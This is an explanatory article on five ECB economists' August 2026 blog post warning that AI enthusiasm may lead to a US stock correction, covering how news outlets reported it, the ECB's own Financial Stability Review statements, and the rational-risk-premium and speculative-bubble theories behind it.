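# The ECB economists' warning of August 2026 that the AI boom could end in a stock market fall

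## What the ECB economists wrote, and what the ECB itself has said

On 17 August 2026 five economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) argued on the bank's blog that US share prices, which enthusiasm for artificial intelligence (AI) has pushed close to record levels relative to profits, are likely to fall. Malin Andersson, Johannes Breckenfelder, Stefano Corradin, Kalin Nikolov and Maria Antonietta Viola wrote in "The AI boom: rational enthusiasm or the next dot-com bubble?" that investors should expect this fall even if today's prices are rational, and that it would hurt the euro area. The post carries the blog's standard disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily represent those of the ECB. Several news outlets nevertheless reported it as a warning from the bank, and at least one described the economists' "correction" as a global crash.

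The ECB sets interest rates for the 21 countries of the euro area. Its main task is to keep the prices of goods and services stable, and it has no target for the stock market. A fall in share prices concerns it indirectly, because households that lose savings may spend less, and companies may find it harder to raise money and may put off hiring. The ECB also monitors financial stability, the ability of banks, funds and markets to keep working through a shock. A steep fall in shares can damage that ability if it forces investors to sell other assets quickly.

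A correction is, by market convention, a fall in share prices of 10% or more from a recent high, though the five economists do not say how large a fall they mean. A crash is a very large and fast fall, with no agreed threshold. A bubble, in the stricter sense, exists when share prices are higher than companies' expected future profits justify. Some writers use the word for any steep rise that ends in a steep fall, whether or not investors made a mistake. The Magnificent Seven are the US companies Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla, whose shares make up a large part of the indices that many funds track.

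The price-earnings ratio is a share's price divided by the company's yearly profit per share. A share that costs €40 and earns €2 a year has a ratio of 20. Investors usually accept a high ratio because they expect profits to grow. The economists use a variant, the CAPE ratio, which divides the price by average yearly profit per share over ten years.

The risk premium is the extra return that investors demand for holding a risky asset instead of a safe one. Suppose a safe bond pays 3% a year, and investors want two percentage points more than that to hold a share they expect to be worth €105 in a year. They will pay €100 for it today. If they instead want five points more than the bond pays, they will pay only about €97. The price falls even though nobody has changed their forecast of the company's profits. Much of the economists' case depends on this mechanism.

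### The argument of the August post

Andersson and colleagues build their case in seven steps:

1. US shares are close to their most expensive level on record relative to profits, as the CAPE ratio measures it. Euro area shares have become dearer too, though by less.
2. Technological revolutions tend to bring a boom and then a bust. The economists name the railways of the 19th century, electricity and radio in the 1920s, and the internet in the 1990s. Each of these technologies did transform the economy, and each time the shares of the companies that adopted it rose strongly before they fell sharply.
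3. Two theories explain the pattern. In the first, investors are rational. Nobody knows how productive a new technology will be, and a chance of enormous profits justifies a high price, since shareholders can lose no more than they put in. While the technology is still a small experiment, investors can protect themselves by spreading their money over many companies. Once the whole economy depends on it, spreading no longer helps, so they demand a higher risk premium, and prices can fall even as profits grow. In the second theory, overconfident investors bid prices above what profits justify, and prices can drop even more sharply when the confidence fades.
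4. Euro area investors own a great deal of US technology stock, mostly through investment funds. Households alone have about €440 billion in it, and they do not necessarily know how concentrated their savings are. Insurers and pension funds also hold significant amounts.
5. Funds can amplify a fall. When savers withdraw money, a fund may have to sell assets to pay them. It sells what is easy to sell first and then, if the fall goes on, other assets at distressed prices. The sales push prices down further and prompt more withdrawals. For this reason the economists treat a fall in the Magnificent Seven as a matter of financial stability and not only as a private loss for shareholders.
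6. European share prices have historically moved closely with US ones. "Old economy" companies dominate the euro area's stock markets and show little of the excitement about AI, but a US correction would affect them anyway.
7. Policymakers have less room to respond than they had after the dot-com boom, because they can cut interest rates less and have less public money to spend. The economists worry most about a fall in shares that coincides with wider market trouble which the authorities cannot easily calm.

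The claim that a fall is likely is based on the level of share prices, the historical pattern and the two theories. The rest of the argument is about the damage a fall would do, and most of it would also apply if the cause were something else, such as a war or a jump in interest rates. A reader can therefore doubt the forecast and still accept that the euro area has a lot to lose.

As a forecast, the post is weaker than its opening suggests. The economists give no probability or date for the correction, and they write that its exact timing is "unknowable in advance". A fall of a tenth in any later year would fit the claim, so it is hard to see what could prove it wrong. The chart accompanying the two theories shows stylised paths that illustrate the reasoning, not data. The wording also softens, from a correction that "is likely" near the start to technological revolutions that "carry risks"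 of a boom and bust in the conclusion.

The economists also accept that prices may go much higher first. They describe the correction as a pullback from "wherever valuations have risen", and say that if AI proves transformative enough, valuations could still be well above today's afterwards. For example, a hypothetical index that stands at 100 today, climbs to 160 and then loses a quarter of its value ends at 120. An investor who sold at 100 in anticipation of the correction would have missed a 20% gain, even though the economists were right that a correction would come.

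The economists are fairly calm about the euro area's own stock markets. Price-earnings ratios there are considerably lower than in the United States, productivity in the information and communication sector is rising, and the mood among digital service companies does not look exuberant. They call the region's adoption of AI "steady if unspectacular".

### From "correction" to "crash"

Andersson and colleagues use the word "crash" once in the post, when they write that the euro area's smaller and less richly valued technology sector "limits the risk of a home-grown crash". They use "bubble" in questions and in references to the dot-com years, but they never state that AI shares are in a bubble.

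Reuters' *AI market correction is coming, ECB blog predicts* (2026), published the same day, was fairly careful. Reuters kept the word "correction" and noted that the post does not necessarily reflect the ECB's opinion, although "is coming" makes a likely event sound certain. It was less careful in two places. It tied the €440 billion to the Magnificent Seven, whereas the economists wrote "US technology equities". It also said that shares may fall even if AI succeeds because companies will struggle to satisfy excessively optimistic bets on profit growth, which is closer to the theory of overconfident investors. In the rational theory, profits can hold up, and shares fall because investors want more compensation for a risk they can no longer spread.

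Three days after the post, the Irish technology site TechCentral.ie published *ECB warns that AI boom could lead to global stock market crash* (2026), which gave a different forecast. The headline attributes the warning to the bank, turns the correction into a crash and extends it from the United States to the world. The article mentions "a group of ECB researchers" and a likely correction, but it attributes other parts of the argument to "the bank" and leaves out the disclaimer. The headline is also weaker than the post in one respect, because it presents a global crash as possible, whereas the economists call a fall of unstated size likely. The article also attributes to the bank a warning of speculative fever beyond the Magnificent Seven, although the economists found little sign of it in European shares.

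TechSpot's *European Central Bank warns AI bubble burst could trigger systemic fallout* (2026) also confuses the economists with the ECB. It credits five economists, then a few lines later quotes their words as something "the ECB said". Its introduction treats the bursting of an AI bubble as impending.

Some of the economists' wording lent itself to headlines. They begin by asking about an "abrupt and painful setback", and they write that a sharp correction would have "severe consequences" for the euro area. Their main comparison is with the dot-com years, when the market eventually fell by far more than the 10% that defines a correction.

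### What the ECB has said in its own name

The *Financial Stability Review*, the ECB's official twice-yearly report on risks to the euro area financial system, is a better guide to the institution's own view, as are the public statements of its president, Christine Lagarde, and its vice-president. In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review, November 2026* (2026), the current vice-president, Boris Vujčić, says the report aims to raise awareness of risks to the system as a whole. The *Review* describes what could go wrong but seldom estimates how likely it is.

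The ECB raised the possibility of an AI bubble almost two years before the August post. Its *Financial Stability Review, November 2024* (2024) included a study of how passive investing, or buying the shares in an index instead of choosing among them, affects market concentration. The review drew attention for a passage on the US market's growing dependence on a handful of companies. The ECB wrote that this dependence raised "concerns over the possibility of an AI-related asset price bubble", as quoted in The Star's *ECB warns of 'bubble' in AI stocks as funds deplete cash buffers* (2024), and saw a risk that disappointing earnings at those companies would hurt markets in other countries too. In its press release of 20 November, the ECB (2024) wrote that high valuations and concentration "increase the odds of sharp adjustments".

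A year later prices were higher. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review, November 2025* (2025) records that global stock markets dropped in April 2025 during the turmoil over US tariffs, recovered quickly and then reached a series of all-time highs. The ECB now found more to justify the prices. It attributed the valuations of the "hyperscalers", the large technology companies that run vast data centres, to their high profit margins, strong earnings growth, low debt and substantial businesses outside AI, and contrasted them with the unprofitable companies of 2000. It still cautioned that sentiment "could shift abruptly" if the earnings of AI companies fell short, and suggested that fear of missing out on further gains might be one reason investors paid so little attention to risk.

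Lagarde was even more relaxed. In a speech in Bratislava on 24 November 2025, covered in Central Banking's *Lagarde says talk of AI bubble misses ‘bigger picture’*, she said that people who dwell on "temporary exuberance" in AI shares may be overlooking the larger point. She was concerned that Europe would miss out on the technology.

War in the Middle East had disrupted energy supplies by the spring of 2026, and the ECB's *Financial Stability Review, May 2026* (2026) puts geopolitical risk first. The ECB wrote that asset prices still looked "stretched by historical standards" and that the valuations of AI-related companies were "closely tied to the continuation of a positive AI narrative". It also described a second AI risk, which could hurt some share prices if AI succeeds. Early in the year, shares in software companies and some large technology companies had fallen because investors feared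 that AI would make existing businesses obsolete.

Vujčić succeeded Luis de Guindos as vice-president between the May and November editions. The ECB's tone sharpened in the autumn. According to *欧洲央行副行长拉响“泡沫警报* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, Lagarde said on 14 September that valuations in the AI industry were very high and that a correction was entirely possible, though nobody could foresee when. The next day the ECB released a podcast in which Vujčić said that price-earnings ratios were at levels not seen for a long time, if ever. He accepted that the valuations might prove justified, but he was troubled that investors' exposure, meaning the value of the assets on which they stood to lose, was large and still growing.

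On 28 September Lagarde appeared before the European Parliament's economic committee. Torbidoni (2026) reports in *Lagarde mette in guardia dalla 'bolla' dell'IA* that Lagarde linked the risk in the markets to company debt. She also estimated that fast and widespread adoption of AI would add 0.3 to 0.4% to productivity each year over a decade.

Vujčić returned to the subject in a speech in Frankfurt on 16 November, published on the ECB's website as *Risks and resilience in the euro area financial system* (2026). He warned that a "reassessment of the AI narrative may trigger an abrupt repricing in markets", as quoted in eNCA's *ECB warns of market risks if AI boom stalls* (2026). He said that new stock market listings, relative to the size of the US economy, were on course to exceed their dot-com peak, and that such surges had often coincided with the top of the market. Share prices had just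 dropped after the US midterm elections raised the prospect of stricter AI regulation, and he took this as a reminder to stay cautious. AFP, the news agency that wrote the eNCA story, summed up the danger as an "AI-linked market crash", but did not quote him using that phrase.

A year earlier the concern had been expensive technology shares. The Swedish business journalist Colliander reports in *ECB varnar* (2026) that Vujčić now added record borrowing, opaque financing arrangements, and competition between AI companies and governments for capital. According to The Brussels Times' *European Central Bank warns rush toward AI could prove costly for investors* (2026), euro area funds had bought AI companies' debt as well as their shares, which left household savings more vulnerable to a downturn.

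The November 2026 edition of the Review came out two days after the speech, and the heading of its overview now listed AI valuations first among the risks, ahead of public finances and geopolitics. The ECB wrote that valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations". The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) adds that the ECB thought competition from cheaper AI models could upset those expectations. In the two previous editions, the ECB had described "market concentration" in the US technology sector only as rising, but it now called it "extreme" in the passage that Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) quotes.

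The most telling change is that one of the ECB's grounds for reassurance, the hyperscalers' low debt, weakened within a year. In November 2025 the ECB listed "little debt" among the reasons why the hyperscalers differed from the companies of the dot-com era. In November 2026 it wrote that AI-related firms were continuing to add debt to their balance sheets, and that circular financing, in which AI companies and their suppliers fund one another's purchases, made it hard to tell how much real demand there was. It still said that euro area banks have no material direct exposure to a correction in AI-related assets, although losses could reach them through their links with funds and other non-banks.

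Lagarde made her strongest statement at the DealBook summit on 18 November, the day of publication. According to the Chinese-language report by 葉 (2026), *歐洲央行總裁稱經濟展現韌性 示警AI過高估值恐面臨修正*, she called AI valuations very high and overambitious and said that they would not escape a correction in the end. This is stronger than her "entirely possible" of September and close to the five economists' position, though she again gave no size or date. The Review uses only "could". It identifies a vulnerability and what might set it off, but does not adopt the economists' claim that a correction is likely.

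EconoTimes' *ECB’s Vujčić Warns as AI Valuations and Fiscal Imbalances Cloud Outlook* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that the ECB wants to keep two existing safeguards, the capital buffers that banks use to absorb losses and the limits on how much debt borrowers may take on. The ECB has not proposed to act on share prices directly.

Investors who sold because of the ECB's earlier warnings would have missed further gains. Share prices reached new highs after the warning of November 2024, as the ECB noted a year later, and again after the warning of November 2025. By mid-September 2026 the S&P 500, the index of 500 leading US companies, had gained 127% since its low of October 2022, according to 金融界. That low was about 3,580 points, so the index was above 8,000, compared with a 2025 peak below 7,000. The ECB had not predicted a fall by any particular date, so the new highs do not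 refute its warnings, but the warnings have so far been no help with timing. The five economists do not claim that theirs is a better guide to timing.

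## Theory with rational investors: why shares can fall even if AI succeeds

The August post's claim that shares can fall even when investors make no mistake rests on one academic paper, *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), by Pástor and Veronesi, finance professors at the University of Chicago. They set out to explain why the shares of innovative companies have so often soared and then collapsed, without assuming that investors were irrational. The paper won the $75,000 Stephen A. Ross Prize in 2025. FARFE, the foundation that awards the prize, wrote in its *Press Release Announcing the Ninth Ross Prize* that the pattern "may be emerging again" in AI shares.

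The two economists had argued in earlier work that uncertainty about a company's growth raises its share price. The 2009 paper adds a reason why the same uncertainty can later lower it.

### Why uncertainty raises prices

The starting point is a textbook formula for a share whose dividend grows at a steady rate for ever:

P/D = 1/(r − g)

P is the share price, D is next year's dividend and g is its yearly growth rate. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return that investors demand, which equals the interest rate on a safe asset plus the risk premium. If investors demand 8% and growth is certain to be 4%, the share costs 25 times next year's dividend.

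Now suppose that growth is equally likely to be 2% or 6%. The average is still 4%, but the share is worth 16.7 times its dividend in the bad case and 50 times in the good one, so a fair price is 33.3 times the dividend, a third higher than if growth were certain to be 4%. Because growth compounds, two extra points of growth raise the value far more than two fewer points lower it.

| Return demanded (r) | Ratio if growth is 2% | Ratio if growth is 6% | Average of the two | Ratio if growth is certain at 4% |
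|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 16.7 | 50 | 33.3 | 25 |
| 10% | 12.5 | 25 | 18.75 | 16.7 |

Andersson and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why Nvidia's share price has risen 20-fold since 2022. Investors paid for a highly uncertain chance that the chipmaker would become the next Google. *AI, the market, and the value of possible worlds* (Beltratti and Bezzecchi, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI shares in general, and warns that a simple comparison with dot-com price ratios can mislead when the range of possible futures has widened so much.

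Prices of this kind can also fall sharply after a small change in investors' expectations. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025), a column by Justin Fox, has a more extreme example, in which investors demand a 10% return and the dividend is $1. If dividend growth is certain to be 5%, the share costs $20. If growth is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, it costs $55.56. If the probability of 1% growth then rises to 60%, the price drops to $46.67, a loss of 16%.

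Fast-growing companies often pay no dividend, so Pástor and Veronesi use the market-to-book ratio, which is a company's stock market value divided by the value of shareholders' capital in its accounts. In their *Stock Valuation and Learning about Profitability* (2003), this ratio rises with uncertainty about a company's average profitability and falls as the company ages and investors learn what it can earn. In their survey *Learning in Financial Markets* (2009), they report that US data fit this pattern, with the median ratio falling from 2.25 for one-year-old companies to 1.25 for ten-year-old companies.

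Pástor and Veronesi then turned to the dot-com boom in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, and their answer was "Not necessarily". They calculated how uncertain investors would have had to be to justify the prices of March 2000, when the technology-heavy Nasdaq index peaked, and found that level of uncertainty high but plausible. Since they chose the uncertainty to fit the prices, the fit proves little. Their better evidence is that the same level of uncertainty also accounts for how sharply share prices swung from day to day, although a mania could also make prices both high and volatile.

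In the lower row of the table, investors are more cautious and demand a return of 10% instead of 8%. The average ratio falls from 33.3 to 18.75, so the share loses 44% of its value although its growth prospects have not changed. Profits would have to be 78% higher to make up the loss. If growth were certain to be 4%, the share would lose only a third of its value. The shares that gained most from uncertainty are therefore the most sensitive to a higher risk premium.

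The example assumes that each growth rate lasts for ever, and the formula breaks down if growth reaches the return investors demand. It also gives no reason for that return to rise. Most importantly, it holds growth prospects fixed, though they usually improve as a technology spreads through the economy. If both possible growth rates rose by two points along with r, the price would not change. Shares fall only if the effect of a higher risk premium outweighs that of better prospects, and the 2009 model is an attempt to work out which effect is larger.

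### From a small trial to general adoption

Pástor and Veronesi imagine an economy with one representative investor, who owns everything and cares only about total wealth, W, at a distant final date. The investor's satisfaction is W^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ measures dislike of risk; the authors set it at 4. The economy's capital, B, grows at a rate ρ, its productivity, and productivity wanders around a long-run average, ρ̄:

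dB = ρB dt

dρ = φ(ρ̄ − ρ)dt + σdZ

Here dt is a short stretch of time, φ is the speed at which productivity returns to its average, and σdZ is a random shock of typical size σ.

Then someone invents a new technology. If the whole economy adopts it, average productivity changes from ρ̄ to ρ̄ + ψ. Nobody can observe ψ. The investor's initial beliefs about it form a bell curve centred on zero, so the investor thinks the technology is as likely to lower productivity as to raise it. Adoption is irreversible and uses up a fraction κ of all capital, 10% in the main simulations. Adopting the technology immediately would be reckless, but a trial by a few companies costs nothing in the model and yields information about ψ. The authors compare the choice to dating before marriage. The trial companies, called the "new economy", are so small that their results don't affect the investor's total wealth.

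The investor watches how productive these companies are and keeps revising an estimate of the gain, ψ̂. The remaining uncertainty, σ̂², shrinks as evidence accumulates. On a fixed date the investor decides whether the rest of the economy should switch, and does so only if

ψ̂ ≥ −log(1 − κ)/A + ½(γ − 1)Aσ̂²

A is roughly the number of years the technology has left in use, minus three. The term with κ spreads the cost of conversion over those years. The other term is the extra gain the investor demands for taking the risk. With the paper's numbers, the hurdle is about four percentage points a year on top of an average productivity of 12%, and only about one technology in fifty clears it.

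As adoption becomes likely, the risk turns into the economy-wide kind that the August post describes. The new companies' shares would then tend to do badly just when everything else does, so the investor demands a higher return for holding them. The formulas for the new companies' market-to-book ratio on the decision date show how much this matters:

without adoption: exp(K + Aψ̂ + ½A²σ̂²)

with adoption: exp(K + Aψ̂ + ½(1 − 2γ)A²σ̂²)

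K contains the terms that are the same in both cases. Without adoption, uncertainty raises the price, as in the worked example. With adoption, it lowers the price, because the number multiplying A²σ̂² changes from +½ to −3½ when γ is 4. With the authors' numbers, if the estimate is almost exactly at the hurdle, the new companies' shares are worth about 80% less with adoption than without it, although their expected profits are almost the same.

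During a successful revolution, each piece of good news raises expected profits but also brings the economy-wide risk closer. Shares climb at first because higher expected profits outweigh the rising risk premium, and fall later when the premium becomes the stronger effect. The paper simulated 50,000 histories. In those that ended in adoption, the new companies' market-to-book ratio fell by an average of 2.9 over five years, from a peak between roughly 4 and 5, and in one revolution in twenty it fell by more than 7.8. The ratio for old-economy companies declined slowly. Booms and busts were larger when the technology was more uncertain and when adoption came faster, and both conditions seem to apply to AI.

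A rational investor would adopt a technology that lowers the value of every share because it raises expected final wealth, even though the path to that wealth is riskier. Pástor and Veronesi also worked out a version with many competing companies, each maximising its own market value. Prices behave the same way, because no company takes account of the risk its decision adds for the others. In a further version, workers eventually receive the whole productivity gain. The boom and bust still occurs, but it is milder with the same numbers.

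### The railway and internet tests

The authors tested the model mainly by looking at beta, which measures how strongly a share moves with the rest of the market. A share with a beta of 2 tends to fall 2% when the market falls 1%. If a technology's risk is becoming economy-wide, the beta of the companies that use it should rise sharply before the technology is widely adopted and fall back afterwards. Volatility, the size of share price swings, should rise as well.

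Pástor and Veronesi studied the internet boom using daily returns from 1992 to 2005, with the Nasdaq index as the new economy and shares on the New York and American exchanges as the old one. Nasdaq's beta doubled from 1.0 to 2.0 between 1997 and mid-2002. Its volatility rose from 11% a year in 1995 to 47% at the start of 2002, while volatility on the older exchanges rose from 8% to 21%. The market-to-book ratio of Nasdaq companies fell from 8.5 to 3.2 in 2.7 years, compared with an average fall of 4.5 points over the same length of time in a simulated six-year technological revolution.

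The numbers match well, but the paper has no independent date for the internet's general adoption. It infers 2002 from the same share prices, because betas peaked and the indices stopped falling that year. Productivity data provide a separate check. Growth in multifactor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, rose from 1% in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004. But labour productivity had already accelerated between 1995 and 2000, as Ben Bernanke, then head of the US central bank, pointed out in a speech that the paper quotes.

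The railway test is more surprising because nobody seems to have examined these share prices this way before. The authors took monthly prices from the New York Stock Exchange for 1830 to 1861 and identified the railway companies by name. The estimated beta of railway shares rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856, then fell to about 1.0 after 1857. Between June 1853 and October 1857, railway shares lost 58% and other shares 34%. Railway shares traded at 24.9 times dividends in 1846 and 6.5 times in 1857. The authors conclude that general adoption came around 1857, soon after the railways crossed the Mississippi.

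These data are thin. Before 1848, the original records have usable returns for at most five railway companies in any month, and for none in some months, so the authors filled short gaps by interpolation. Each beta estimate uses only 36 monthly observations. There was also a banking panic in 1857, which would have pushed shares down whatever investors thought of railways. The authors reply that shares had started falling before the panic, and that the gap between the interest rates on weak and strong companies' bonds was unusually wide from 1857 to 1859, a sign that investors were demanding higher returns for taking risk. That is reasonable evidence of a higher risk premium, but it does not show that railways were the cause.

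### What happens when adoption can come at any time

Gutierrez and Ready (2026) raised a more serious challenge in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, which appeared five months before the August post. They reran the model with the original authors' code and concluded that its bust results largely from a simplification. The August post does not cite their paper.

In the version with the equations above, the investor decides once, on a date fixed in advance. If the estimate is just short of the hurdle as that date approaches, a little good news can change the outcome from no adoption ever to adoption on that date, and the risk premium jumps. In real life, companies can adopt a technology whenever they like. The 2009 paper also includes a version with flexible timing. It reports that the market-to-book ratio still rises and falls, and concludes that its findings are unaffected.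 Gutierrez and Ready plotted the share price instead of the ratio, and found that with the original settings it climbs steadily until adoption.

Good news now brings the expected date of adoption forward a little at a time, so the risk premium rises gradually over the whole revolution and never fast enough to outweigh the better prospects for profits. The market-to-book ratio still falls, because the companies' capital grows faster than their share price. Gutierrez and Ready tried 16 combinations of settings and found no bust in any of them. They could produce one only with extreme assumptions, including that most of any shock to profits fades within half a year and that the technology turns out at least four standard deviations better than expected.

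The difference between a ratio and a price is crucial for the August post, because Andersson and colleagues predict a correction of "valuations" and then describe the losses that euro area households would suffer. A price-earnings ratio can fall because profits catch up with the price, in which case nobody loses money. According to Fox, the simplest lesson of the 2009 paper is that the ratios of AI-linked shares will fall as the technology's economic importance becomes clear. That is easier to defend than a forecast of falling prices, and would worry the ECB far less.

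The dot-com evidence also looks weaker than it first appears. If a rising risk premium causes the bust, share prices should fall while expected profits are still improving. Gutierrez and Ready compared share prices, analysts' profit forecasts and actual profits for the fifth of Nasdaq companies that were most expensive relative to their sales, and found that all three fell together. The original authors had likewise attributed the Nasdaq's collapse to plummeting profitability in 2000 and 2001 in their earlier work. In that account, rational investors were reacting to bad news about profits, not to the technology's success.

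Pástor and Veronesi argue that theories of irrational investors usually don't explain why betas rose, though they accept that irrationality may have played a part. A panic that spread from technology shares to the rest of the market might also have raised the measured beta. Economy-wide risk probably did increase around 2000, but it seems much less likely that this increase alone brought prices down.

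Researchers disagree about how well the model suits AI. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a review of the evidence for an AI bubble, finds that the mechanism fits AI better than a story of pure mania, because it allows a technology to have real value while investors remain very unsure how much. The review is persuasive on why prices might be high for good reasons, but Gutierrez and Ready, who criticise the model's explanation of the fall, have the better case on that point. They conclude that if an AI bubble does burst, fear of economy-wide adoption is unlikely to be the reason.

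### Can anyone predict a rational bust?

Even if the original model is right, it does not imply that a fall is likely. The investor in the model never expects share prices to drop. The price is always fair, meaning that it offers an average return high enough to compensate for the risk, and across all 50,000 simulated histories average returns were exactly what the investor had expected. The boom and bust appears only when a researcher looks back at just the histories in which the technology was adopted. The original paper therefore describes the bubbles as "observable ex post but unpredictable ex ante".

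Andersson and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they write that boom-bust patterns "are only identifiable with hindsight". But they present it as uncertainty about when the correction will come, whereas in the model nobody can know beforehand whether one will come.

The best reply is that companies and households already use AI widely, so it is no longer one untested invention among fifty. In the simulations, technologies that end up everywhere normally go through a boom and then a bust. Anyone confident that AI will be one of them has reason to expect a boom and bust in AI shares too.

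But other investors can reason this way too. Suppose a share will be worth €80 if the whole economy adopts AI and €130 if it does not. If investors put the chance of adoption at 40%, the fair price is €110, ignoring the return they require for waiting. An economist who is certain of adoption can predict a fall to €80. If everyone is certain of it, however, the price is already €80 and the economist has no fall to predict. The reply works only for someone who knows better than the market how likely adoption is, and the five economists do not claim to.

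A fall can also be "likely" when shares are fairly priced, because a fair price rules out a loss on average but not a loss in most cases. In Fox's example with odds of 60:40, the share costs $46.67. It then has a 60% chance of dropping to $11.11, when investors learn that growth is low, and a 40% chance of rising to $100. The price is fair because the large possible gain offsets the more likely loss. AI shares may well be like this. But the share in this example falls because growth disappoints, so the example does not explain how shares could fall even if AI succeeds.

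The rational theory therefore supports a more modest claim than the August post makes. Shareholders may not do well even if AI succeeds, because a higher risk premium can cancel out much of the profit growth. Showing that a fall is probable requires evidence from outside the model, such as what followed similar prices in the past.

### Was AI already an economy-wide risk by 2026?

If investors already regard AI as a risk to the whole economy, today's share prices should reflect at least part of the higher risk premium, and the remaining fall would be smaller. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure how much of the premium is already in prices.

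The change seems to have begun well before ChatGPT. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Firms’ Systematic Risk*, used employees' CVs and job advertisements to estimate how much US companies invested in AI between 2010 and 2018. Companies that invested more saw their betas rise, while the risk specific to each company tended to decline, so their shares stayed about as volatile. Investment in robotics or in other information technology had no such effect. This is the shift the 2009 model describes, but it was small. A company whose AI workforce grew by one standard deviation more than average had a beta 0.05 higher. The increase was also twice as large on days when the market did well as on days when it did badly, and investors mainly want compensation for shares that fall in bad times.

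More recent data show a much stronger link between AI and share returns. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models and handles about 2% of worldwide AI use. They measured how closely each company's shares moved with growth in AI use from January 2024 to April 2026. The most exposed fifth of companies went on to outperform the least exposed fifth by 0.6% a week, and the gap remained when they allowed for the general rise in technology shares. Exposure was highest in retail, so the effect extends well beyond technology companies.

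Borri and colleagues say their results are consistent with a technology whose risk has become economy-wide, but they also offer a simpler explanation, that investors kept revising their views about which companies would gain from AI. The simpler explanation looks better, because a gap of 0.6% a week comes to more than 30% a year, which is implausibly large as a reward for risk alone. Also, when investors start to demand a higher return, prices fall at first, whereas the exposed shares were rising.

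Gutierrez and Ready looked for that lower price and did not find it. They cite a survey in which about 70% of companies were actively using AI, and argue that under the original model, AI shares should by this stage have been falling while profits rose. From October 2022 to December 2025, the shares and profits of companies held by five large AI funds rose together. They acknowledge that nobody can precisely measure the probability of economy-wide adoption, so the turning point could still be ahead. Using AI for some tasks also falls far short of reorganising production around it.

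Some investors had begun to worry about AI's success for a different reason. Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* links a sell-off in 2026 to a widely read scenario by Citrini Research, in which AI destroys the business models of many established companies. This fear is about which companies will earn the profits, so investors can partly protect themselves by owning both the winners and the losers, but no mix of shares can avoid the risk in the 2009 model.

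Heavy investment made AI an economy-wide risk earlier than Pástor and Veronesi's model allows. They assume that the new economy is negligible in size until general adoption, and they concede that their model cannot explain the heavy investment that often accompanies technological revolutions. But AI companies were already large by 2026. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on long-lived assets in 2025 and were forecast to spend about twice as much in 2026. They add that these companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match. Index fund investors, and the suppliers and lenders who depend on the spending, are therefore already exposed to losses if AI disappoints.

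## Theory with overoptimistic investors, and signs of it in 2026

If AI shares cost more than the companies' expected profits justify, there is a firmer basis for forecasting a fall than the rational theory provides. Andersson and colleagues discuss this possibility, in which overconfident investors bid prices too high until their confidence fades, in only two sentences and a footnote. The footnote cites Scheinkman's *Speculation, Trading, and Bubbles* (2014) and Hong and Stein's *Disagreement and the Stock Market* (2007).

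Both works are more about disagreement than about optimism. A company's shares can be overpriced even when investors as a whole have a sensible view of it, if some are much more hopeful than others and the doubters can't easily bet against the shares. Investors usually bet against a share by short selling, which means borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. The lender charges a fee and can ask for the share back at a bad moment, and the possible loss has no limit because the price can keep rising. Many funds' rules forbid short selling. Most doubters therefore just avoid the share, and the optimists set its price.

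### Paying more than one's own valuation

Suppose two groups of investors both think a share is worth €100 today. Tomorrow each group will study the news and independently decide that the share is worth either €80 or €120, with equal odds. Whichever group is more optimistic always has enough money to buy all the shares.

| Group A's view tomorrow | Group B's view tomorrow | Price if nobody can sell short | Price if short selling is free and easy |
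|---|---|---|---|
| €80 | €80 | €80 | €80 |
| €80 | €120 | €120 | €100 |
| €120 | €80 | €120 | €100 |
| €120 | €120 | €120 | €120 |
| Average | | €110 | €100 |

Without short selling, the share will sell for €120 in three cases out of four, so its expected price tomorrow is €110. Investors will pay that much today (ignoring interest), although they all think the share is worth €100. The extra €10 is the value of being able to sell to somebody more optimistic. If doubters can sell short as eagerly as optimists buy, the price settles midway between the two views and the extra €10 disappears.

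The premium grows with disagreement. If each group's valuation will be either €60 or €140, today's price is €120, even though the average valuation is still €100. The premium also grows with the number of chances to resell. If both groups revise their original valuations by another €20 up or down the day after tomorrow, today's price rises from €110 to €115, because tomorrow's buyer may also be paying for a chance to resell.

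If investors were entirely rational, a group that valued the share at €80 and saw others paying €120 would wonder what the others knew and raise its own valuation. In their survey of this research, Scheinkman and Xiong (2004) present overconfidence as one reason investors keep disagreeing. Each group trusts its own information too much and learns too little from the other's.

The full model comes from Scheinkman and Xiong (2003), in *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles*. They had the internet shares of 1998 to 2000 in mind, according to the abstract of a draft by Scheinkman and Xiong (2002). Two groups watch a company's dividends and two streams of news about its prospects, and each group exaggerates how informative one of the streams is. The price is

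P = f̄/r + (f̂ − f̄)/(r + λ) + q(g)

Here f̂ is the current owner's estimate of the rate at which the company can pay dividends, f̄ is the long-run average of that rate, λ is the speed at which it returns to the average, and r is the interest rate. The first two terms are what the owner thinks the dividends are worth. The last term, q(g), is the value of being able to resell, and it rises with g, the other group's estimate minus the owner's. The owner sells as soon as g is large enough to cover the cost of trading.

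This explains why the theory predicts heavy trading. In the example, whichever group owns the shares today has a one-in-four chance of selling all of them to the other group tomorrow. In the full model, when trading costs almost nothing, shares change hands every time the other group becomes the more optimistic one. A tax on share trading would greatly reduce trading but only slightly reduce overpricing, because even infrequent chances to resell are valuable.

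The model supports the August post less directly than the footnote implies. Investors' overconfidence is constant in the model. Prices swing as the two groups' opinions move apart and together, but the premium never disappears for good, and a final collapse would need a cause from outside the model.

### What happens when more shares come to market

An increase in the float, the number of tradable shares, could trigger a fall in share prices. When a company lists on the stock market, it usually sells only a small part of its shares. A lock-up then prevents founders, employees and early investors from selling theirs, typically for about six months.

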